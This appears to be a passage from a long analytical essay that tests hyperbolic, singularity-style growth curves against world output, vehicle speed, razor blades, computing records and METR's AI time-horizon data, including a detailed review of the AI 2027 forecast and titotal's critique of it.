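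Roodman's date of 2047 depends on growth returning at once to the fitted curve, which it left decades ago. On a hyperbolic curve, the time left until the singularity is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. Output on the fitted curve grows by about 6.3% a year in 2019, which leaves 29 years. With the same B and the actual growth rate of the 2010s, about 52 years would be left, and the singularity would come in the early 2070s.

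*Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post that uses another set of estimates, shows the same change in doubling times. The doubling of world output that ended in 1860 took 100 years, the one that ended in 1900 took 40, and the one that ended in 1975 took 15. The next doubling took 20 years. The one after that, from 2000 to 2019 in Roodman's data, took 19.

### Does a mechanism support the curve?

Roodman argues that his projection is more than curve fitting, because standard economic theory predicts the same growth law once output can be reinvested in technology and the workforce.

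*Modeling the Human Trajectory* gives the example of an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. Investment over the next generation is therefore four times as large, and each input rises by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. That triples every input and multiplies output by nine, to 36. By the same arithmetic, output reaches 1,764 after a third generation.

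The loop is plausible, but it produces faster-than-exponential growth only if its links are strong enough. Roodman's B implies that technology has not become much harder to improve over the very long run. It corresponds to a φ of about 0.2 (standard error 0.18) in the notation of Kremer's research equation, with spending in place of people. Roodman also recalculated Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the United States between 1930 and 2015 on the same basis, and got a φ of −3.0.

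His model can still explode at that value, but much more slowly. He finds that φ would have to be below about −9 to prevent an explosion. Putting −3.0 into his conversion formula gives a B of about 0.15, which puts the singularity almost two centuries away at the growth rate of the 2010s. Even this estimate is too favorable to an explosion, because the formula assumes that the workforce still grows in response to output, which the demographic transition has largely ended.

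Roodman answers that ideas may have become harder to find in recent decades without any clear trend over the longer run. That may be true of the past ten thousand years, but the recent measurement of the link seems more relevant to a forecast of the next thirty years than a value inferred from the whole curve.

### An outside view, and what infinity means

Roodman calls the exercise that produced the 2047 date an outside view and does not offer the date as his own prediction. "Outside view" is Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's term in psychology for a forecast based on how often things happened in the past instead of on the details of the present case. The inside view of the world economy is that population growth will slow, poorer countries will finish catching up, and output growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. Roodman wants to use the long record to challenge that view without replacing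 it.

Outside views work best with many comparable cases, such as the costs of a hundred past railway projects. Gross world product has only one history, with 35 observations in the preferred fit, and the choice of equation determines what counts as a base rate. Roodman accepts that a rival model with separate eras of growth is arguably also an outside view.

Like Johansen and Sornette, he does not take the infinity literally. He notes that his equation leaves out the time new technology takes to spread, the way people change how they invest when circumstances change, and the natural resources that production uses up.

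To explore the last of these, Roodman simulated an economy with technology, capital, population, skills and natural resources. With resources fixed, he chose starting values that made output explode around 1800. In a second run, resources renewed by 0.1% a year and production depleted them. The renewal moved the takeoff about a thousand years earlier, but the growing economy then exhausted its resources and output fell to zero.

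The simulation shows that accelerating growth can come before a crash as well as a boom. Until shortly before the peak, an observer who saw only the output curve could not have told which was coming. The simulation is not a forecast of collapse, since its numbers are illustrative and nobody in it responds to the shortage.

In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman argues that because his model makes the expected value of future output infinite, giving the model even a tiny weight makes the overall expectation infinite too. This seems too strong, because if infinite output is an artefact of the equation, so is the infinite average. But a small chance of very fast growth can still have a large effect on an average.

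### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson described the same history as a series of separate eras, each with exponential growth. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) fitted two million years of world product with three such "modes": hunting, farming and industry. A later blog post, *The great cycle rule*, gives rounded doubling times of 250,000 years for foragers, 1,000 for farmers and 15 for industry.

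Hanson found that each growth mode multiplied world product by a few hundred and grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. If the pattern repeats, the next mode should appear within a century and double output within days. Growing by a factor of a few hundred takes eight or nine doublings, or 120 to 135 years at the industrial pace, and Hanson wrote in 1998 that the industrial mode had already lasted about a century.

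Hanson described this as only weakly suggested by the data, and the caution was justified because the pattern rests on two transitions. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a short message to a mailing list, Hanson (1998) estimated that the next doubling time would be between one month and four years, but two years later his estimate was days.

Hanson's modes also lead to a singularity. If every mode lasts for the same number of doublings and grows a hundred times faster than the last, each is a hundredth as long as the one before, and infinitely many fit into a finite time. The mode after industry would last little more than a year. Over many modes, the steps approximate a hyperbola. A growth rate that rises a hundredfold while output rises about three-hundredfold corresponds to a B of roughly 0.8.

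### Smooth acceleration or steps

Garfinkel preferred an account with less of a pattern, in which the Industrial Revolution may have been a one-off change and growth before it may have been irregular, with a rough limit on how fast each type of society could grow. Garfinkel doubted that one variable, some noise and a few constants could describe such a complicated history.

In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano defended smooth acceleration partly by counting parameters. A simple hyperbola needs three numbers (a starting level, s and B), while three exponential eras need six (a starting level, three growth rates and the two dates when the rate changes). A model with more adjustable numbers will usually fit better even if it is wrong. And if the two kinds of model seem equally likely at the start, any particular set of six numbers deserves less initial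 belief than a particular set of three, because there are many more sets of six to choose from.

Christiano also argued that three clean exponentials fit badly after 1500, when the data are best, because growth kept speeding up for centuries. Another commenter found the counting argument only mildly persuasive, since people know something about what caused the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Christiano replied that with enough separate causes, growth starts to look continuous again.

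Counting parameters is a sound way to compare clean exponentials with a hyperbola, but it can't be used to compare the hyperbola with Garfinkel's favoured alternative, which is too loosely specified to have a parameter count. Roodman made the related complaint about the whole debate that any curve fits any data if the errors are defined as whatever the curve leaves unexplained, so a fair comparison needs a stated model of the errors. His own model has one, and its results for the nineteenth century count against smooth acceleration. He accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, though he knows of no simple theory that would produce them.

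The two pictures are also harder to tell apart than they sound. Suppose farmers make up 1% of humanity and double every 1,000 years, while everyone else forages and doubles every 250,000. Farming is an abrupt change for the people who adopt it, but world population growth rises gradually, from about 0.001% a year to 0.035% some 6,600 years later, when farmers are half the total. Christiano suggested that apparent jumps in world growth come from faster-growing groups becoming a large share of the whole.

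The choice matters most for interpreting the slowdown since the 1960s. If acceleration is the underlying trend, the slowdown is a temporary departure, and B helps to estimate the date of the explosion. If the Industrial Revolution was a single event, there is no trend to return to, and Garfinkel concluded that there is less reason to expect another explosion. If it was one step in a sequence, there could be another, as *A note on historical economic growth* observes, but two past steps are a poor guide to when it would happen. Roodman gives significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are over, but he thinks artificial intelligence is the most plausible cause of another.

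## Technology curves for aircraft speed, razor blades and computing

The world economy has only one history, but there are many technologies to compare, and engineers usually know something about what limits each one. This makes it easier to examine whether an accelerating curve had a cause that could continue.

### Vehicle speed

In 1953 the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the top speed of vehicles against time. In his 1961 essay *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, the rocket engineer and science fiction writer G. Harry Stine recalled that the office wanted to convince people that space flight was coming. The curve reached orbital speed in late 1957 and escape speed, enough to leave the Earth for good, shortly afterwards. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957 and sent a probe past the Moon in January 1959.

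The forecast was impressive. The technology writer Kevin Kelly claims in *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, published on The Technium, that none of the technology for such journeys existed in 1953. This is an overstatement, because German V-2 rockets had reached space in the 1940s and both superpowers were working on long-range missiles. Anyone who knew about the missiles had a reason to believe the curve.

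Stine extended the curve much further. A running man reached 10 miles an hour, a horse 30, and a train 128 in 1905. Aircraft reached 500 in the late 1930s and the speed of sound in 1947. The speed of each type of vehicle rose steeply and then levelled off, but a faster type always took over, so the joined curve kept getting steeper. Stine concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982" and worried that this was too conservative.

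Stine plotted speed on a logarithmic scale against time on a reversed logarithmic scale. The curve still bent upwards, which he took as a sign of extraordinary acceleration. A hyperbola is straight on these scales only if time is measured back from its singularity, and it bends upwards if time is measured back from any later date. The bend may therefore only reflect the choice of date.

Stine admitted he had no idea how anyone would reach such speeds, but he inferred from the curve that a scientific breakthrough must be coming. His other curves implied that people born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents, and that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces.

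Physicists knew in 1961 that no vehicle could reach the speed of light, and rockets face practical limits far below it. A rocket speeds up by throwing out propellant. To gain a speed v with exhaust that leaves at speed u, it must start with e^(v/u) times its final mass. The best chemical exhausts leave at about 4.4 kilometres a second. Gaining 11 kilometres a second, roughly the Earth's escape speed, takes a starting mass 12 times the final mass, gaining 22 takes about 150 times, and gaining 44 takes about 22,000 times.

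Going faster needed a new kind of engine or a great deal more money. Apollo crews travelled at nearly 25,000 miles an hour from 1968, but NASA's share of US federal spending had already peaked at over 4% in 1966, and it fell to about 1% by 1975. A slide reproduced in another post on The Technium shows top vehicle speed levelling off for decades. The writer Damien Broderick wrote in a 1996 mailing-list message, *Re: PREDICTION: Naive extrapolation*, that when he asked Stine about these forecasts, Stine replied that science fiction was still too conservative.

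Stine suggested that the trend arose because accumulated knowledge, computers and better management were shortening the time needed to develop new machines. But he did not measure this, and a fast vehicle does little to help engineers design a faster one.

### Razor blades

In March 2006, after Gillette introduced a five-blade razor, *The Economist* plotted the number of blades against time. Gizmodo's *Moore's Law for Razor Blades* reports that the graph had five data points and implied fourteen blades by 2100. According to Rayner's *Waiting for the razor blade singularity*, a hyperbola implied an infinite number by 2015.

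Rival versions of this result are easy to produce. The table uses the years the main razors went on sale and two hyperbolas with B = 1. One hyperbola passes through the last three razors, and the other comes from a least-squares line fitted to 1/(number of blades) for all five.

| Year | Blades | Curve through the last three | Curve fitted to all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1971 | 2 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
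| 1998 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 2003 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 2006 | 5 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Infinite in | – | 2018 | 2037 |

The first curve matches the last three razors exactly, and the straight line underlying the second accounts for 99% of the variation. Neither fit gives any reason to expect a sixth blade. Rayner noted that razors had stayed at five blades for nearly five years. A few makers have since sold razors with six or seven blades, whereas the first curve gives 60 for 2017.

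Someone could invent a feedback loop for razors in which each new model forces a rival to add another blade. This would explain why the number of blades rises, but not why each round should be shorter than the last. Gordon Moore, whose observation about the number of components on a chip became Moore's law, also used a joke to show how ridiculous it was to extrapolate exponentials. In 1975 he projected the diameter of silicon wafers and got nearly two metres for 2000. The Technium recounts that wafers reached 30 centimetres.

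### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that technological progress in general speeds up because of a feedback loop, in which the more capable methods from one stage are used to create the next. Computers are the clearest example. Engineers designed the first ones with pencil and paper and assembled them with screwdrivers. According to Kurzweil, later designers chose the high-level parameters, and software worked out twelve levels of detail below them.

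*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, turns the loop into equations. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers:

V = c1 · W

dW/dt = c2 · V

Together these equations make W grow in proportion to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. So on Kurzweil's own assumptions, using better tools to build better tools does not produce faster-than-exponential growth. To get that, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* multiplies the right-hand side of the second equation by N, the resources people devote to computing, and assumes that N grows exponentially. Knowledge then follows a double exponential, which has no singularity.

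The acceleration therefore comes from rising spending, which is an input to the equations. Kurzweil could answer that better computers attract the spending, which is plausible. But if spending (N) rises in proportion to knowledge (W), knowledge grows at a rate proportional to W², which gives a hyperbola with a singularity.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* also considers that equation. Kurzweil rejects it because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because the data looked like a double exponential. He had found that computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by its end. These are reasonable grounds for preferring the double exponential, but that choice does not follow from the loop.

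Kurzweil's plainer statements imply another curve. In the version that Bess criticizes in *Appendix L*, progress doubles in the fourteen years from 2000, doubles again in the next seven, and so on, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. These periods add up to 28 years, so progress becomes infinite in 2028.

Kurzweil also appeals to milestones in the history of life and technology, which get closer together towards the present. Critics object that he chose the milestones himself. *Modelling singularities in macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) reprints one such list, which has 27 entries, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. On average, each entry is about 2.3 times as old as the next.

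Anyone who divides recent history more finely than ancient history will produce a list like this. If each doubling of age gets about the same number of entries, the gaps between entries are proportional to their age, and the rate of milestones follows a hyperbola that becomes infinite around the time of writing. A medieval chronicler using this method would have found a singularity in the Middle Ages. Kurzweil responded by combining fifteen lists from different sources, which shows that the pattern was not one person's choice but can't remove a bias that all the lists share. Tools surely changed more slowly in the Stone Age than they do now, but these lists are a poor measure of how much more slowly.

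### Six records of information technology

Performance records leave researchers less room to choose which events to count. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) analyzes six series collected by other researchers, in which each point is a new record. Three series measure how much data a given volume can store, how much data a cable can carry, and how many calculations a machine can do each second. The other three measure the same things per dollar. Five of the series begin in the nineteenth century, and they run through successive technologies, such as punch cards, magnetic tape and disks.

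The researchers who collected the data had treated all six trends as exponential. Nagy and colleagues instead fitted the general growth law and estimated B from the data. Unlike Kremer, they allowed for correlation between errors close together in time. The estimate of B was positive and statistically significant in all six series.

They did not claim to have found a singularity, and the uncertainty about its date was "much too large to enable any meaningful timing". They also compared the hyperbola with Kurzweil's double exponential and with two exponentials joined at a break, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four, but the differences were too small to establish which curve was best. All three curves stay close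 together within the data and diverge sharply afterwards. The same problem affects the much shorter record of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

By contrast, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) summarizes the evidence as showing that individual technologies improve by a constant percentage each year over the long term. It describes the S-curves that some researchers see in such data, where fast growth levels off, as short segments of a noisy exponential. Both findings could be right if each technology improves at a constant percentage rate and its successor improves at a higher one.

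Nagy and colleagues also proposed an explanation for the hyperbola. An innovation arrives when the last of its many requirements is complete. The latest of many random completion times usually follows one of three standard distributions. If F(t) is the probability that the innovation has arrived by time t, they take its cost to be −log F(t), because the probabilities of independent technologies multiply while their costs add. Performance is 1 divided by cost.

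One of the three distributions then gives exponential growth, one gives slower growth and one gives a hyperbola. The theory allows all three, so Nagy and colleagues still had to use the curve to choose among them. The distribution that gives a hyperbola sets a latest possible date for the innovation. At that date cost is zero and performance is infinite, so choosing this distribution already assumes the singularity. The explanation also contains no feedback loop, because better computers do not speed up the next requirement in it.

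Later work by the same group had a similar problem identifying causes. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2012) compared Moore's law, in the general form that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, with Wright's law, by which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Both fit past data equally well, as an engineer remarks in MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology*. This is expected whenever production grows exponentially. The two laws give different forecasts only if production growth changes, which is when a forecaster most needs to know which one is right.

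### Computing since the forecasts

The history of some of these technologies suggests that their growth accelerated for reasons that could not keep recurring. According to The Technium, IBM set the pace for hard disks from 1956 to 1991 and increased their density by about 25% a year. As competitors with faster-improving disks appeared, IBM raised its target to 60%, and the industry passed 100% a year in the late 1990s. The cost of communications halved every 79 months before the United States deregulated the industry around 1993, and every 12 months afterwards, once optical fibre was in place. These events fit two joined exponentials better than a smooth hyperbola. Growth in disk density has since slowed sharply, to less than 20% a year in the 2010s.

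Engineers had a physical reason to expect long-lasting progress in chips. In the late 1960s, the engineer Carver Mead calculated that a chip's efficiency rises with the cube of the reduction in its scale, so halving the size of its parts makes it eight times as efficient. Smaller parts were also faster and cheaper. Vehicles had no comparable advantage, because higher speeds need more energy. Mead's calculation was a reason to expect chips to keep improving for as long as engineers could shrink the parts, but not a reason to expect the improvement to accelerate. Part of the benefit ended around 2005, when smaller transistors stopped using proportionately less power and clock speeds levelled off.

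*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* forecast that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in late 2022 for $1,599, performs about 83 trillion 32-bit calculations per second. That is 5.2 × 10^13 per $1,000, or about 1/200 of the forecast. At the card's advertised peak for 8-bit arithmetic, which is much less precise, the shortfall is about twelvefold.

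The formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives about 5 × 10^10 calculations per second for 2005. Reaching the 32-bit figure from there took ten doublings over almost 18 years, or one every 21 months. The formula gives a doubling time of about 14 months in 2005 and 11 months by 2023. Computing kept improving, but on this measure it did not keep accelerating.

### Combinatorial innovation

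Another explanation for hyperbolic curves is that inventions combine earlier inventions. Ten elements can form 1,023 different combinations, counting each element alone, and twenty can form more than a million. Bellina and colleagues build on an equation in which the number of new elements depends on the number of possible combinations of the M existing ones. Larger combinations are less likely to succeed, so a combination of i elements gets a weight α^i, with α between zero and one. Adding up all the combinations gives approximately

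dM/dt = ν · (1+α)^M

where ν sets the time scale. Each new element multiplies the rate of invention by 1 + α. The rate therefore rises in proportion to its own square, which makes it a hyperbola with B = 1. Bellina and colleagues apply versions of this idea to several series.

| Series | What combines | Resulting curve |
|---|---|---|
| Historical milestones | Any number of earlier milestones | Hyperbola in the rate, B = 1 |
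| World population | Pairs of people | Hyperbola, B = 1 |
| World output | Output and people | Hyperbola, B = 0.5 |
| US patents | Any number of technology codes | Exponential |

They criticize earlier writers for attributing population and milestones to one process because both gave hyperbolas. This criticism is correct, but in each case they chose which things combine so that the result would match a curve they already knew. For most of the series, they have no separate evidence that things combine that way.

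Bellina and colleagues justify using pairs in their population model by pointing out that reproduction involves two people. But doubling the number of men and women only doubles the number of couples, while their equation quadruples births. The fitted equation predicts that world population will rise by about 120 million a year, which they describe as matching the actual increase of about 75 million. It is also hard to see what a pair of milestones such as the Milky Way and the invention of zero would produce.

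Bellina and colleagues argue that singularities come from treating time as continuous, and that a model with separate steps has none. As with Ord's delays, this is true if the steps have a fixed length, but the steps in their own milestone forecast shrink. They forecast the next two milestones for 2045 and 2065, the second after the singularity they calculate for 2058. But each gap is about two-thirds as long as the one before, so if this pattern continues, infinitely many milestones will arrive by about 2103.

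Patents offer a better test because the patent office records which technology codes each invention combines. The number of patents rises exponentially with the number of codes, as the model predicts. Until 1980, the number of codes rose roughly in a straight line over time, so patents grew exponentially and there was no singularity. Bellina and colleagues take this straight line from the data, and the model does not explain it. If new codes also came from combining old ones, as new milestones do in the first model, their number would explode too. Whether combination leads to steady or explosive growth therefore depends on how new codes arise.

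## The length of tasks that AI can complete

The best-known record of what AI systems can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests them. It starts in 2019, whereas records of computing speed go back to the nineteenth century, but forecasters have already drawn a curve through it that goes to infinity. METR estimates each system's time horizon, the length of task the system can complete with a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task.

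### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of METR's tasks are problems in programming and machine learning. METR pays people to do them and averages the times of those who succeed to get each task's length. AI systems then try the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each system's results showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A system's 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which its curve passes through 50% and 80%.

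The curve is logistic, so each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures) by the same amount. METR found that the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which implies a drop of about 0.6 per doubling. A system with a 50% horizon of one hour would therefore complete 80% of 12-minute tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

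A one-hour horizon means that a system can replace an hour of human work, though the system may need much less time to do it. In a note that METR (2026) published in January, one of the method's main authors corrected the common misreading that such a system can work alone for an hour.

The horizon also depends on which people are timed. METR found that people new to its code took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in it as its staff did. Timing experts instead of newcomers would shorten every system's horizon. But if it shortened them all by the same factor, the doubling time would stay the same, so the trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves.

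### Doubling times and the limit of the test

METR's original paper, from March 2025, found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 systems. The table gives the doubling time of the 50% horizon in days.

| Period | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
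| Since 2019 | 195.8 | 196.5 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 | 130.8 |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

The 196.5 figure relies on the old estimates for systems from before 2023, which METR did not retest. In the other two rows, changing the tasks was enough to make progress look considerably faster. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

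In March, METR (2026) fixed a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and those of earlier ones by less. A cut of 20% is about a third of a doubling, so it lengthens the doubling time since 2024 by only a few days.

Later estimates of the doubling time by others are closer to four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) gives 4 to 4.5 months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four.

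The test no longer has enough long tasks to measure the best systems reliably. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Its January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. METR's running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR (2026) had already said in a progress report for February that it needed longer tasks. It said its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust, and by early September it had added no later system. The measurements are therefore worst for the months in which an accelerating trend should have become easiest to see.

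### The AI 2027 curve

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. One of the scenario's supporting forecasts, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the forecast's two methods extends METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for such a system.

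Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months in March 2025. Lifland gave a 45% probability to super-exponential growth, 45% to exponential growth and 10% to slowing growth. Jurkovic gave 40%, 50% and 10%, respectively. In the super-exponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the infinite series adds up to 4/0.1, or 40 months, whatever the starting horizon. In the growth law from the first section, shortening each doubling by 10% corresponds to a B of about 0.15. This is a hyperbola with a much smaller exponent than the ones Kremer and Roodman fitted, but it still reaches infinity within a few years because the first doubling is short.

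If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the curve reaches an infinite task length after 45 months. The table compares this curve with an exponential that has the same start. Task lengths are in working time, so a month is 160 hours and a year is 2,000 hours. The table leaves out a separate speed-up that Lifland and Jurkovic added to account for AI systems helping with AI research.

| Date | 80% horizon, each doubling 10% shorter | 80% horizon, exponential |
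|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| March 2026 | 1.9 hours | 1.6 hours |
| March 2027 | 38 hours | 10 hours |
| March 2028 | 5 years | 64 hours |
| September 2028 | 6,800 years | 1 month |
| December 2028 | infinite | 256 hours |

The forecast date for a superhuman coder also depends much less on the required horizon with the hyperbola than with the exponential. Lifland's median requirement was a horizon of ten years and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. Reaching the longer horizon takes over two years more on the exponential, but about eight months more on the hyperbola.

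The date does depend on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If each took 5% less, task length would reach infinity in September 2032, and if each took 15% less, in September 2027. The original forecast included no uncertainty in this number, although Lifland added some in a May 2025 update.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist with the pseudonym titotal objected to both the curve and the reasons for it in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One complaint was that the date when the curve reaches infinity does not depend on the starting horizon, so a system with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach infinity on the same day as one with a horizon of 15 minutes.

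AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* replies that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the system already is. This is right, and the growth law works this way when s and B stay fixed. A nanosecond is about 40 doublings below 15 minutes, so a horizon that started there would take almost 25 years to double once and about 246 years to become infinite. But this does not make the predicted date any better supported, because the date still depends entirely on the present doubling time, which METR's data determine roughly, and the rate at which doublings shorten, which the data hardly determine at all.

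titotal demonstrated this by fitting two curves to METR's data. One was the AI 2027 type of hyperbola, with the rate of shortening left free. In the other, the logarithm of the horizon follows a quadratic, so its growth rate rises in equal steps, as in Ord's example of a curve that never becomes infinite. Both curves have three adjustable numbers, and they fit almost equally well. By 2030 the hyperbola is infinite, while the quadratic curve gives a horizon of a few months. With other assumptions about which data points to trust, titotal produced six curves that put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the past and said that it would have been happy to publish that part of the critique itself.

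The critique also uncovered errors. When titotal ran the model backwards from 2025, its output did not match the earlier data. The AI Futures Project traced this largely to a bug in the part of the model that represents AI speeding up research, and fixing it moved the median date nine months later. The super-exponential version then fitted the past better, though the project admitted that this was luck, since nobody had checked the fit before publication. It also conceded that the forecasting model had not produced a graph that the project had shared widely and on which its members plotted new systems as weak support for the forecast. Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median for this method from August 2027 to November 2029.

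### Reasons for expecting shorter doublings

Lifland and Jurkovic gave the recent speed-up as one reason for their curve. METR's first report had found a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024–2025, compared with seven months for the whole period. They acknowledged that the shorter figure was based on few data points. It is evidence that growth became faster, but a single increase in the growth rate, without continued acceleration, would also have produced it.

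Their second reason is that a person probably needs few new skills to go from one-month to two-month projects, but may need several to go from one-day to two-day tasks. In its reply to titotal, the AI Futures Project builds on this by distinguishing specialized knowledge, which matters most in short tasks, from the ability to plan, divide up work and notice mistakes. Long tasks use these abilities repeatedly, so one improvement should help with tasks of many lengths.

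This is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The 10% rule implies that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes 63% as long as going from one-day to two-day tasks, and the forecast offers no data to support that figure. titotal doubts that the later doubling would be faster at all for current AI systems, because they learn from examples, and there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for year-long ones. Another argument was that companies were releasing systems sooner after training them, which supposedly hid some of the acceleration. titotal pointed out that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland and Jurkovic withdrew the argument.

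The skills argument also does not support the same 10% at every task length. In the reply, Lifland says he intuitively expects substantial acceleration to begin somewhere between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months, and he judged the curve too aggressive at short horizons. He kept it because he found no better curve that was equally simple. His May 2025 update had already allowed the acceleration to start at various horizons, with a 25% chance that it was present from the beginning. titotal objected that a forecaster who thinks the acceleration has not started can't also use the recent speed-up as evidence for it.

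### What an infinite horizon would mean

The remaining reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth is the only one that implies an infinite horizon. METR defines the horizon by comparison with people, so a system that outperforms people on tasks of every length should have no finite horizon. If someone will build such a system at a finite date, the horizon must become infinite by then, and exponential growth can't produce an infinite horizon in finite time.

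Lifland and Jurkovic raised this argument in a 2025 footnote but doubted it. METR scores a system on whether it succeeds, and a system can beat people at very long tasks while still failing most of them. The people METR timed had a horizon of about 90 minutes by the same measure, because they also failed more often as tasks got longer. A system as capable as those people would therefore have a finite horizon.

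The AI Futures Project later became more confident, partly because of a thought experiment about human programmers working at 100 times normal speed. These programmers could attempt a task 100 times in the time a person normally gets for it. If the attempts are independent and the programmers can tell when one has worked, they need only a 1.6% chance per attempt to succeed at least 80% of the time. Their horizon would be infinite if that chance never fell below 1.6%, however long the task. The attempts would not be independent if a programmer repeated the same mistaken approach every time, but the example still shows that a very fast system could have an infinite horizon without being infallible.

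The impossibility of infinite quantities is a strong objection to forecasts of infinite population, but a weaker one to forecasts of infinite horizons, because a horizon is not an amount of anything. titotal does not think that horizons should shoot to infinity, and a physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog called super-exponential trends "unphysical". But if a system completes 95% of one-minute tasks, engineers can lengthen its horizon by gradually reducing how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer.

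| Drop in log-odds per doubling of length | Success on eight-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8% | 30 minutes |
| 0.3 | 57% | 15 hours |
| 0.15 | 83% | 6.8 working years |
| 0 | 95% | infinite |

In the last row the system still fails one task in twenty. Its horizon is infinite because its success no longer depends on length.

The same example shows that a forecaster can infer little about the horizon's path from the possibility that it becomes infinite. If the drop shrank to zero in a straight line over time, the horizon would become infinite at a finite date, but successive doubling times would be proportional to 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/20 instead of each being 10% shorter than the last. The horizon could also grow exponentially for years and then jump to infinity when one new system crossed the threshold. The AI Futures Project judges such a late change conceivable but less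 likely than an earlier, gradual one, and the forecast depends heavily on that judgement.

### The later AI Futures models

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the original forecast. The model still uses a super-exponential trend by default, though users can choose an exponential or a slower curve. In the reply to titotal, the project says it should have given super-exponential growth more weight than its original 45%.

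The new model measures how difficult it is to double the horizon by the required increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Each doubling takes a smaller increase than the one before, by a median of 8%. If effective compute grows at a steady exponential rate, the model gives the old curve with B at about 0.12. If investment or chip production slows, the doublings can take longer even though each is easier than the last. The new model is an improvement because it connects the date to inputs that people can track separately.

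The median date for a superhuman coder moved from 2027–2028 in the old model to 2032 in the new one, even though the project became more confident in the super-exponential trend. Most of the change came from modeling differently how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Continuing acceleration or one change of pace

The doubling time falls from 197 to 131 to 89 days as the starting date moves later. Steady acceleration would produce this pattern, but so would a single speed-up around 2024, because the three periods overlap and a later starting date leaves out more of the slow years.

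In METR's data, the time horizon was about 5 minutes for GPT-4o (May 2024), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon rose twelvefold in the first 287 days and twelvefold again in the next 346 days. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, the second rise would have taken about 197 days.

This is only weak evidence against continuing acceleration, because METR's interval for GPT-4o runs from 3 to 10 minutes and the result depends on the starting point. Measured from the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, the doubling time was about 117 days up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 97 days afterwards, which is a mild acceleration. The forecasts are also still close together compared with the uncertainty in the measurements. On the AI 2027 numbers, the hyperbola is only 1.8 times as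 high as the exponential in September 2026 and 3.7 times in March 2027, whereas the top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is more than four times the bottom.

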